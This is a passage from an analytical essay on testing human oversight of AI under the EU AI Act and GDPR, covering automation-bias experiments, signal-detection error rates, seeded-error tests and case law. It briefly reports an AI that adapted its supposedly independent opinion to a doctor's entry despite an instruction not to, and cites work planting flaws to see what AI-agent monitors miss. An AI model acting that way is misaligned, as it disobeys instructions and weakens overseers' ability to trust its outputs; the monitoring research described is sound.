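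The conference paper attributes the results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust or reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. This fairly describes how rarely people followed the advice, but it underrates the effect of a small influence that always runs in the same direction. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain a German and an equally good Italian, and the system always prefers the German. If recruiters who would otherwise choose at random follow the system 55 per cent of the time, they select 450 Italians instead of 500. They override the system in nearly half of the cases, but Italians still get a tenth fewer jobs.

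The participants' beliefs about themselves are at least as important for Article 14(4)(b). Their self-reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. They also rated the generic version as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had explained the difference to them. A provider will therefore learn very little about users' behaviour by asking whether they feel aware of their bias.

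The experiment was artificial. The professionals never met the applicants, the job consisted of adding numbers, and the pay rewarded performance, which the generic version predicted better. A real recruiter also has to obey discrimination law. But in follow-up interviews, which covered 13 participants, people put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that the experiment's incentives were close to those at work. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), presents the findings as material for future standards and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

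A more recent experiment had a similar result. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems, some of which preferred candidates of a particular race (*No Thoughts Just AI*). People's choices reflected the system's preferences, as the title of HCAMag's article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates.

Earlier research on public officials suggested that people trusted advice more selectively, when it confirmed what they already thought. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for a similar pattern and found that participants' own preferences affected their choices about as strongly with AI as without it. The AI's advice apparently added its own bias to theirs.

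### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure the harm more directly, because each case has a known diagnosis. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

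Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The gap after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points in each. Nobody had to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants did.

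The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that these doctors would have done better on their own. Some of the gap reflects help that the second group did not get rather than harm from the errors. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial also cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

In a smaller comparison from 2026, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the software was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy.

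*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which has the most dramatic figures. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspected breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
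|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. The suggestions were simulated, and their error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors may do less damage in total, but people may also be less prepared for them.

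Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers used a classifier to try to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The classifier did hardly better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The analysis did not examine what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, which is the case that matters for oversight.

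### What warnings, explanations and friction achieve

The easiest remedy is a warning, and it has some effect. In three experiments by Vicente and Matute, participants played doctors classifying tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI system assisted them with 60 samples and made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time, another that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Participants told the error rate were less inclined to follow wrong suggestions than those told the accuracy rate, although the two statements mean the same.

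In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. In the third, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than people who had AI and a warning, so the warning reduced the harm but did not remove it. However, participants were judging simple coloured images, and other research that Vicente and Matute review has not clearly shown that telling people about errors protects their decisions. Still, a provider can apply the first result without extra expense. The software company could state in its instructions that the program wrongly rejects 3 in 100 qualified applicants, rather than that it treats 97 per cent of them correctly.

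Vicente and Matute also measured whether people adopt the system's bias. After the 60 assisted samples, participants classified 25 more on their own, and warnings reduced how much they repeated the system's errors. In one of Vicente and Matute's earlier studies, people had kept making the errors after the assistance ended. A recruiter who switches off the hiring program for a difficult case may therefore still judge the file as the program would have.

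Training has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. The Pakistani doctors still made errors after 20 hours of training, and in the early experiment with two-person crews it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Taking an implicit association test, which is designed to detect unconscious bias, may help. HCAMag reports that bias in the CV experiment fell by 13 per cent when participants took one first. But psychologists dispute how well the test predicts behaviour, and it concerns social prejudice rather than attention to a machine.

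Explanations have been the most disappointing remedy for automation bias. They are meant to help a recruiter, for example, notice when the program has given a low score for a bad reason. But a meta-analysis cited by Vicente and Matute found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together, and in some studies explanations increased trust in wrong advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see the grade for nationality on the screen, and it still influenced them in favour of Germans.

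The kind of explanation may make a difference. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study with chest X-rays, reports that explanations help people check the evidence if people can verify the explanations against the image. The AI's advice was wrong in 6 of the study's 24 cases. In hiring, "education: minus" gives a recruiter nothing to check, while "no recognised bakery qualification found on pages 1 and 2" would prompt them to look at page 3. Someone who looks at the evidence may still miss the error.

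Many designers would have the overseer decide before seeing the AI's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups scored higher than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent.

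Because the AI was mostly right, the trial measured how well doctors use good advice. The face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues is more informative about how well people resist bad advice, and its result is not encouraging, since the people who answered first agreed with more of the AI's errors.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI seemed to adapt its supposedly independent opinion to what the doctor had already entered, despite an instruction not to. A provider that uses this method should therefore have the program finalise its score before it receives the recruiter's answer.

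Other kinds of friction have less evidence behind them. Laux and Ruschemeier mention slower decisions, simpler tasks, on-screen reminders and records that reveal a pattern over time, but these ideas come from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts. All of them take time. If recording a first opinion adds one minute to each of the chain's 400 daily alerts, the work grows from 20 hours to almost 27, and the chain needs a fourth recruiter. If it doesn't hire one, the extra step increases the workload that helped cause the bias.

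### Rejecting good advice

Remedies against automation bias can also make people too sceptical. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, with the strongest aversion among highly trained experts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its potential benefit was lost. The doctors may have distrusted it or used it badly. The bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct had a similar problem.

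Article 14 does not mention excessive distrust of AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred human error to a shift of power towards machines. They also point out that the provision gives providers an incentive to encourage doubt, for example by attaching a note about possible errors to every output. Such a note would look like compliance, but the deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences when advice is wrongly rejected. The draft's heading refers to "human factors" as well as automation bias, which leaves room for a requirement on excessive distrust.

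A standard that covers both failures needs two figures, the detection rate and the false-override rate, which is the share of a system's correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Of the chain's roughly 400 daily alerts, 56 concern bad rankings and 347 are false alarms. If recruiters catch 60 per cent of the bad rankings and override 5 per cent of the correct ones, they miss 22 bad rankings and override 17 good ones, a total of 39 errors. A strong warning might raise the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-override rate to 10 per cent. The recruiters would then miss 11 bad rankings but override 35 good ones, a total of 46 errors.

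The chain might still prefer the warning, because missing a bad ranking can deprive a qualified applicant of a job, while a wrong override usually means only an unnecessary interview. But it should check who gets those 18 extra interviews a day. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. If the chain's recruiters do the same, the extra interviews will go mostly to applicants who share their nationality, and a warning about automation bias won't prevent it.

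## Testing whether oversight works

The comparison between 39 and 46 errors a day assumed that the chain knew how many bad rankings its recruiters catch and how many good ones they reject. Recruiters can't learn this from experience, because a bad ranking they accept looks to them like a good one. Somebody has to test them, and the legislators did not specify how. The Commission's demand for "objectively verifiable criteria" helps applicants only if the criteria measure whether recruiters catch errors.

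### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe tests ranging from checklists to experiments with real overseers. With a checklist, an auditor would confirm that the recruiter has completed suitable training, has learned about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. In an experiment, recruiters would supervise the program for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary, and overrode the outputs that needed overriding.

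A checklist is cheap and gives every company the same questions, but a company can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. Its length is also arbitrary. Langer and colleagues took their sample items almost directly from Article 14, and point out that the list could go on indefinitely, with items such as the skills an overseer needs or a limit on time spent on the task. If the items stay vague, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible one. Vague items would be hardest for small firms without a compliance department.

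*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a more detailed list of questions for recruitment tools based on language models, including which design choices reduce automation bias, whether the interface offers several alternatives instead of one prediction, and whether overseers can adjust rankings outside a few predefined situations. The software company could answer them all truthfully without knowing whether a recruiter has ever caught a mistake.

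Such lists can still reveal defects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template in which companies record who monitors what and who may intervene. Filling it in for a hiring system showed that responsibility could get lost between two designated overseers, a problem that an experiment with one recruiter at a screen would have missed.

Current practice relies heavily on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with two kinds of verification: controls, such as documentation and organisational safeguards, and tests that measure how a system behaves. All seven activities it lists for human oversight are controls, including confirming that an operator can take over at any time and keeping tamper-evident logs. For technical robustness, five of the seven are tests. The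 mapping is not meant to be exhaustive, but it suggests that engineers have established ways to test software under stress and far fewer ways to test the person overseeing it.

The main expense of an experiment is people who can design and interpret it. Langer and colleagues expect companies to need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and they warn that results from one workplace may not hold in another. Comparing designs also takes a lot of data. Suppose recruiters catch 60 per cent of bad rankings on one screen and 70 per cent on another. The company needs about 712 judgements of bad rankings, 356 per screen, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If each recruiter judges ten bad rankings, that takes 72 recruiters. In practice it takes more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

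Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where it gives no clear result. But a company can clearly pass a checklist and still have poor oversight, as with the warning on the login screen. It seems better to choose the method based on what the assessor needs to know. An inspector can press the stop button, and a technician can trace an override to the interview calendar, but only a test with people can show whether they notice errors.

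Companies also need to know when to test again. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to retest. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, the later version of their paper, lists timing among the main difficulties. A new release of the hiring program may correct its errors on the diplomas that recruiters have learned to watch for but misjudge others, so last year's test result may no longer apply.

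### What the Commission's researchers expected

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre accepted that no standard could prescribe oversight measures for every system. It wanted clear requirements for how providers select, implement and test measures, leading to "verifiable outcomes". It also wanted the standard to define criteria for testing how effectively the measures prevent and minimise risks, "involving natural persons as required".

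This is closer to an experiment than to a checklist, because it concerns the effect on risk and puts people into the test. But "as required" leaves room for dispute about when a provider must include people. The software company might argue that its own engineers' review of the screen is enough. The brief is also less demanding on oversight than on risk management in general, where it calls for testing with "metrics and thresholds". The entry on oversight mentions parameters and criteria but no thresholds. The brief only offers points for standards writers to consider and does not bind JTC 21.

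"Testing for automation bias" is the only heading that mentions testing in the contents list of DIN's published draft oversight standard. Other clauses may also contain tests, and the headings do not show whether a provider must involve people in testing, or how many. If the tests look only for over-reliance on the system, they cover only part of what an overseer does.

### Two rates and two kinds of cost

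Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers clues until there is enough evidence to intervene. An overseer's performance then consists of the share of wrong outputs they detect (H) and the share of correct outputs they override (F).

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 5 per cent of them are wrong. The overseer has a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-override rate of 5 per cent. Of the 500 wrong outputs, the overseer catches 300 and misses 200. But rejecting 5 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs creates 475 new errors. The total is 675 errors, compared with 500 with no oversight.

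Whether this overseer does more good than harm depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the share of wrong outputs, M the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrong override. Without an overseer, the average cost per output is p·M. With one, it is

p·(1 − H)·M + (1 − p)·F·W

The first term covers the errors the overseer misses, and the second covers the ones the overseer adds. Oversight helps if this total is lower than p·M, which simplifies to

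p·H·M > (1 − p)·F·W

With the figures above, the left side is 0.03·M and the right side is 0.0475·W, so a missed error must be more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong override (475 ÷ 300). In hiring, this is probably true if a wrong override only leads to an unnecessary interview. It is less obvious if the recruiter wrongly rejects someone whom the program correctly recommended, because the override then deprives a good applicant of the job. No test can determine who should set M and W.

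The condition assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision. This holds when there are only two options, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant. But a doctor who notices a wrong insulin dose may replace it with another wrong dose. If only 80 per cent of justified overrides led to the right decision, the overseer would correct 240 errors instead of 300, and 735 would remain. A missed error would then have to be about twice as harmful as a wrong override. The condition also leaves out the overseer's time, which at three minutes per output would come to 500 hours.

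Two published definitions support judging oversight by its results. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU institutions, requires oversight to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It also lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that people and machines work better together. Both definitions cover more than the number of errors. Because severity matters and an average can hide the most harmful errors, a tester should report the detection rate for those errors separately.

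### Better systems are harder to oversee

An overseer who improves the results of a poor system can worsen those of a good one. In the table, the detection rate stays at 60 per cent and the false-override rate at 5 per cent, and only the share of wrong outputs changes.

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors left | Oversight helps if a missed error costs more than |
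|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.33 wrong overrides |
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 450 | 850 | 0.75 wrong overrides |
| 500 (5%) | 300 | 475 | 675 | 1.6 wrong overrides |
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 495 | 535 | 8.25 wrong overrides |

In the bottom row, the overseer increases the number of errors from 100 to 535. Real overseers may behave differently when errors are rare, perhaps by overriding less. But a standard with a single minimum detection rate for all systems would not account for the figure that changes most in this table. A provider that halves its program's error rate should therefore check whether oversight is still worthwhile in its current form.

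One remedy is to show the overseer only doubtful outputs. On the chain's busy day, 70 of 7,000 rankings were bad. At the rates above, recruiters who reviewed all 7,000 would catch 42 bad rankings and overturn about 347 good ones. If they review only the 400 or so alerts, they catch 34 bad rankings and overturn 17 good ones, as in the earlier example. Reviewing only the alerts therefore prevents many wrong overrides and saves many hours.

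The drawback is that 14 bad rankings never reach a recruiter, and a test that covers only the alerts will not count them. The recruiters catch 60 per cent of the bad rankings they see but only 48 per cent of all bad rankings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends an end-to-end figure for companies that use AI agents in their own research, namely the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A provider of an alert-based system could report the same figure but would still need the false-override rate, which that figure leaves out.

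### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory also separates how well overseers can tell right from wrong outputs from how readily they override. In its simplest version, every output gives the overseer some impression of being wrong. These impressions form a bell curve for the correct outputs and a second, higher one for the wrong outputs. The further apart the curves are, the easier the task. The distance is

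d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. An overseer who overrides at random has the same detection and false-override rates, so d′ is zero. For rates of 60 and 5 per cent, it is about 1.9.

The same recruiter could override only when much more certain. With d′ still at 1.9, a false-override rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a detection rate of about 33 per cent. Out of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, this recruiter would miss 333 and wrongly overturn 95. That leaves 428 errors, compared with 500 with no overseer and 675 in the previous case. A rule requiring a detection rate of at least 60 per cent would fail the recruiter for being more cautious, even though this leaves fewer errors.

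The ranking reverses if a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong override. The eager recruiter's weighted error total is then 1,475 (200 × 5 + 475) and the cautious one's is 1,760 (333 × 5 + 95), both lower than the 2,500 without an overseer. Testers can therefore measure both rates and calculate d′, but they cannot determine the right degree of caution until someone has decided how to weigh the two kinds of error.

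A test that measured only automation bias would not distinguish skilled users from merely cautious ones. A provider could pass it by alarming its users, because the test would detect the drop in over-reliance but not the good rankings that users overturned.

### Why testers plant errors

To calculate a detection rate, a tester needs to know which outputs were wrong. In ordinary work nobody knows, and wrong outputs may be rare. Seeded errors solve both problems. The tester places wrong outputs among real ones and records whether the overseer notices them.

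The number of seeded errors depends on how much certainty the tester wants. An overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors on average has a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 out of 29. If an overseer does catch all 29, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is at least 90 per cent. With 28 errors the chance is 5.2 per cent, slightly above the 5 per cent limit for that confidence level. The test needs 46 seeded errors to allow one miss and 61 to allow two.

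Waiting for natural errors would take far longer. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the recruiter would have to review about 2,900 cases to encounter 29 errors, which would take about 145 hours at three minutes each. Someone more reliable than the recruiter would also have to recheck all 2,900 cases to find the errors.

An overseer who detects 95 per cent of errors would pass a test with 29 seeded errors and no misses allowed only 23 per cent of the time, and one who detects 99 per cent would still fail a quarter of the time. A provider that wants to pass reliably needs a larger test. It may also need a lower target, because even very experienced radiologists did badly in the mammography experiment. Although 29 cases are enough to confirm excellent performance, they are too few to measure mediocre performance precisely. If recruiters catch 17 of the 29, the plausible range for their true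 detection rate runs from about 40 to 75 per cent.

The test also needs correct outputs. If an overseer accepts all of 59 correct outputs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the false-override rate is at most 5 per cent. With the 29 seeded errors, that makes 88 cases, which would take a recruiter about four and a half hours. Langer and colleagues are right to worry about the resources needed for experiments that compare several designs, but a provider needs far fewer to check one finished design against a fixed target.

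The tester must also decide whom the result should describe. If one recruiter catches 29 seeded errors, the result is evidence about that recruiter, which is useful to the chain. The software company wants to know about its users in general, so it should spread the errors over many people. If five recruiters judge six errors each, and the correlation between one person's answers is a moderate 0.2, their 30 answers contain only about as much information as 15 answers from different people.

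The choice of errors matters at least as much as their number. If recruiters caught twenty-nine misread dates, that would show that they check dates, but not that they check diplomas. A provider can seed mistakes that the program made during development, in proportions that reflect how often and how badly each type harms applicants. But it can't seed mistakes it doesn't know about, so a good score is weak evidence that recruiters would catch unexpected failures, which are arguably the main reason for having a person there.

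Finally, about a third of the test outputs are wrong (29 of 88). A recruiter who sees that many mistakes in a morning will become suspicious, and people detect errors less well when they are rare, as in the laboratory work on face matching. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so results probably overstate detection in practice. The chain could avoid much of this by mixing seeded cases into everyday work. Adding two a day to the 400 alerts would take six minutes and produce 29 wrong outputs in 15 working days, although that total would be for the team, not for each recruiter.

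### Airports, laboratories and medical devices

Airport security has used this method for years. While a bag is being X-rayed, the software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the screener's live picture. The machine records whether the screener reacts and, if so, shows that the threat was fictional. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration uses such images to measure how often its officers spot them. Screeners also get immediate feedback, which most recruiters never receive.

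Airports have an advantage over the supermarket chain because everybody agrees what a gun looks like. But the detection rate alone is not enough, because a screener who sent every bag for a manual search would catch every projected weapon and cause severe delays.

Clinical laboratories in the United States face a related test. They must process test samples, whose results only the assessor knows, alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. No patient is waiting for the results of the test samples, so a mistake on them harms nobody.

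AESIA is more cautious about live work and restricts its forced-error mode to test environments, because using it in production could cause a real error. The deployer runs it before the system goes live and later as training, with data and cases like those in production. For the insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. The exercise therefore also tests the assumption that a person who rejects a wrong output then makes the right decision.

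It can be sensible to seed errors either in live use or in a copy of the system, depending on whether the software can cancel an error before it harms anyone. If an airport screener misses a projected threat image, nobody is affected, although the screener still has to inspect the real bag underneath. The hiring program could insert a fictional applicant and delete the file after the recruiter's decision. If it instead altered a real applicant's score, it would have to restore the score during the two-day hold on rejections. No one should put a wrong insulin dose into a real patient's treatment plan, so the doctor should be tested in a copy of the system.

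Standards writers can adapt a precedent from medical devices more directly, because it is itself a technical standard. IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering, requires a manufacturer to describe who will use the device and where, and to identify the situations in which a mistake in using it could cause harm. With an infusion pump, for example, a nurse might enter 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10. The manufacturer improves the design through repeated trials, then runs a final evaluation in which intended users handle the selected situations under realistic conditions. If they make mistakes, the manufacturer has to investigate why and whether a better design could prevent them.

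The standard sets no pass rate. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants for each distinct group of users in this final evaluation. With 15, a problem that affects one user in five will show up at least once in 96 per cent of tests, and one that affects one user in ten in 79 per cent. Such a test is good at finding defects in a screen but too small to estimate how often users notice that the AI's output is wrong. A manufacturer of an AI-based device could extend the test fairly easily by giving each participant several situations in which the output is wrong.

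These examples weaken the argument that testing overseers is impractical, but the companies with the most advanced AI don't seem to have tested theirs. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted failures in the work of AI agents to see what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. They know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

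### Why override rates and review times mislead

The program already records figures that assessors might use, above all how often people override it and how long they take. But the override rate, p·H + (1 − p)·F, combines justified and unjustified overrides, so very different overseers can produce the same rate. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the rate was 7.75 per cent (775 overrides).

| Overseer, with 775 overrides | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left out of 500 without oversight |
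|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter in the example | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| A much better recruiter | 475 | 300 | 325 |
| Someone who overrides at random | 39 | 736 | 1,197 |

Among real bail judges, the better and weaker ones overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the override rate did not distinguish them. Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the chain's override rate falls from 8 to 2 per cent, the program may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped checking its rankings. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse still, because recruiters could meet it by rejecting good rankings.

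Review times are informative mainly when they are very short, like the twelve seconds per application in the earlier example. A three-minute review may include a phone call or a careful search for reasons to agree with the score, and skilled reviewers are often faster. A provider that knows assessors look at the average can also lengthen reviews without improving them by adding a delay before the "confirm" button works.

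Researchers who study how people use AI advice have more refined measures of reliance, but most of these share the problem. The agreement rate is 100 per cent minus the override rate. The switch rate counts how often people who first disagreed with the system change their answer to match it. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures what fraction of the distance to the system's answer a person moves. If a recruiter would have given an applicant 60 points but settles on 45 after seeing the program's score of 40, the recruiter has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. That move is an improvement if the applicant deserved 40 and a mistake if the applicant deserved 60. Reliance is appropriate only if people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so a tester needs to know the right answers here too.

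Override rates and review times are still useful as warning signs. A sudden drop in either is a good reason to run a test with seeded errors. Both measures are also easy to collect every day, while seeded errors give only a few results a week.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose a wide set of measures, including overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the time they take to resolve a problem, and the system's performance with and without oversight. Comparing performance with and without oversight is the most direct measure. In the example, this means comparing 675 errors with 500, which requires no theory of how the overseer reached a decision.

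Companies can also look back at what oversight missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI developers take random samples of AI-generated work and record what kind of human review each item had, which defects were found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. For the supermarket chain, an experienced recruiter could reread some of the rejections that colleagues had confirmed. This catches real mistakes, including types that nobody thought to seed. But it counts only the mistakes that someone eventually recognises, so oversight will look better than it is if nobody checks carefully.

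### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All of these calculations need a right answer for each case, and judgements about fairness often lack one. Automation bias is hard to prove for the same reason. Langer and colleagues add that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They also ask whether a fairness-monitoring tool succeeds if it detects only one type of violation. A tester could choose one definition and report a precise detection rate, but people who preferred another definition would have no reason to accept that rate.

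One option is to test overseers only on undisputed errors. The provider can plant rankings that ignore the third page of a CV or miscount years of experience, and measure how many the overseers catch. This gives a reliable figure for only part of the job, and the provider should say so, because someone who is good at spotting ignored pages is not necessarily good at spotting discrimination.

Another option is to let a panel decide. Five experienced recruiters could read 100 files independently, and the tester could keep those on which at least four agree. If 70 files remain, they make a usable test, but an overseer's judgement matters most on the 30 disputed files, and dropping them makes the job look easier than it is. The panel may also agree because its members share a prejudice. Reporting the number of excluded files would at least show how much of the work the test leaves out.

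A tester can sometimes check for discrimination without knowing the right decision in each case, by testing whether overseers treat like cases alike. For example, two comparable groups of recruiters could review the same 100 rejected applications, identical except that one set has women's first names and the other has men's. If recruiters reinstate 18 of the women and 30 of the men, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. This would be evidence that the overseers add a bias of their own.

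## When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

Swapping the first names on 100 files can show whether recruiters treat women and men alike, but not whether a recruiter or the program decided on a rejected applicant's file. EU data protection law regulates the question of who decided separately from the AI Act, and a hiring arrangement can satisfy one law while breaching the other.

### Two laws and one recruiter

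Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The duty to respect this right falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For the hiring program, this is normally the supermarket chain.

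The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the chain must let applicants obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. But if a recruiter is involved enough in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and the chain needs no exception. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to put a person somewhere in the process, and regulators have had to define how much that person must do.

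Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether oversight reduces risk, which depends on results, while Article 22 of the GDPR is about whether a person took a real part in a particular decision, even if that person decided badly. For example, the American bail judges sometimes overrode the algorithm, so their decisions would hardly count as solely automated, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

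### More than a token gesture

The EU's data protection authorities, then acting as the Article 29 Working Party, set out their test in guidelines on automated decision-making finalised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines. Under them, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

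To count, human involvement must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect the controller to record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. In one of their examples, a system produces what is in effect a recommendation. If a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

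The guidelines also cover an employer much like the supermarket chain, a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications. Such a business may find it impossible in practice to identify suitable candidates without first sifting out irrelevant applications automatically. The authorities accept that automated shortlisting may then be necessary for entering into a contract. The chain could try this argument for its 7,000 applications, but it would have to give every rejected applicant the right to human intervention.

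### A credit score as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. A woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score after a lender turned her down. The agency told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

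The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, and the bank could not give one. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

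Under the ruling, a hiring program's score could itself be the decision even if a recruiter formally signs the rejection. The software company would probably be in SCHUFA's position if it scored applicants on its own account and sold the scores to several chains. If it only supplies the program, or runs it on the chain's instructions, the chain remains responsible under Article 22. The judges did not specify how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it.

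### Uber's two employees

In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal decided a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud after software flagged suspicious patterns. Uber said that members of a risk team investigated these patterns and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The district court had accepted this as a human decision in 2021.

The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The burden of proof mattered, because the employees may have done careful work that Uber failed to document. The ruling is relevant to oversight rules because two people had to agree, as in the AI Act's rule on biometric identification, and this did not make their involvement meaningful.

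The question was easier in a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid. No person took part in these deductions, so they were automated decisions.

The EU has since adopted the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Companies cannot avoid this requirement by arguing that an automated decision is necessary for a contract.

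### What counts as heavy reliance

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines effective oversight by its results, and "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, not just a formality. This definition of "meaningful" is stricter than the 2018 guidelines, under which a careful recruiter with poor judgement would still be meaningfully involved. The EDPS does not present the paper as an interpretation of the law, so a company could not be in breach merely for failing to meet its definition.

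The EDPS paper is more useful on why people agree with a system. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system acts alone. The chain would then assume that the recruiter's sign-off catches no errors until it had evidence to the contrary.

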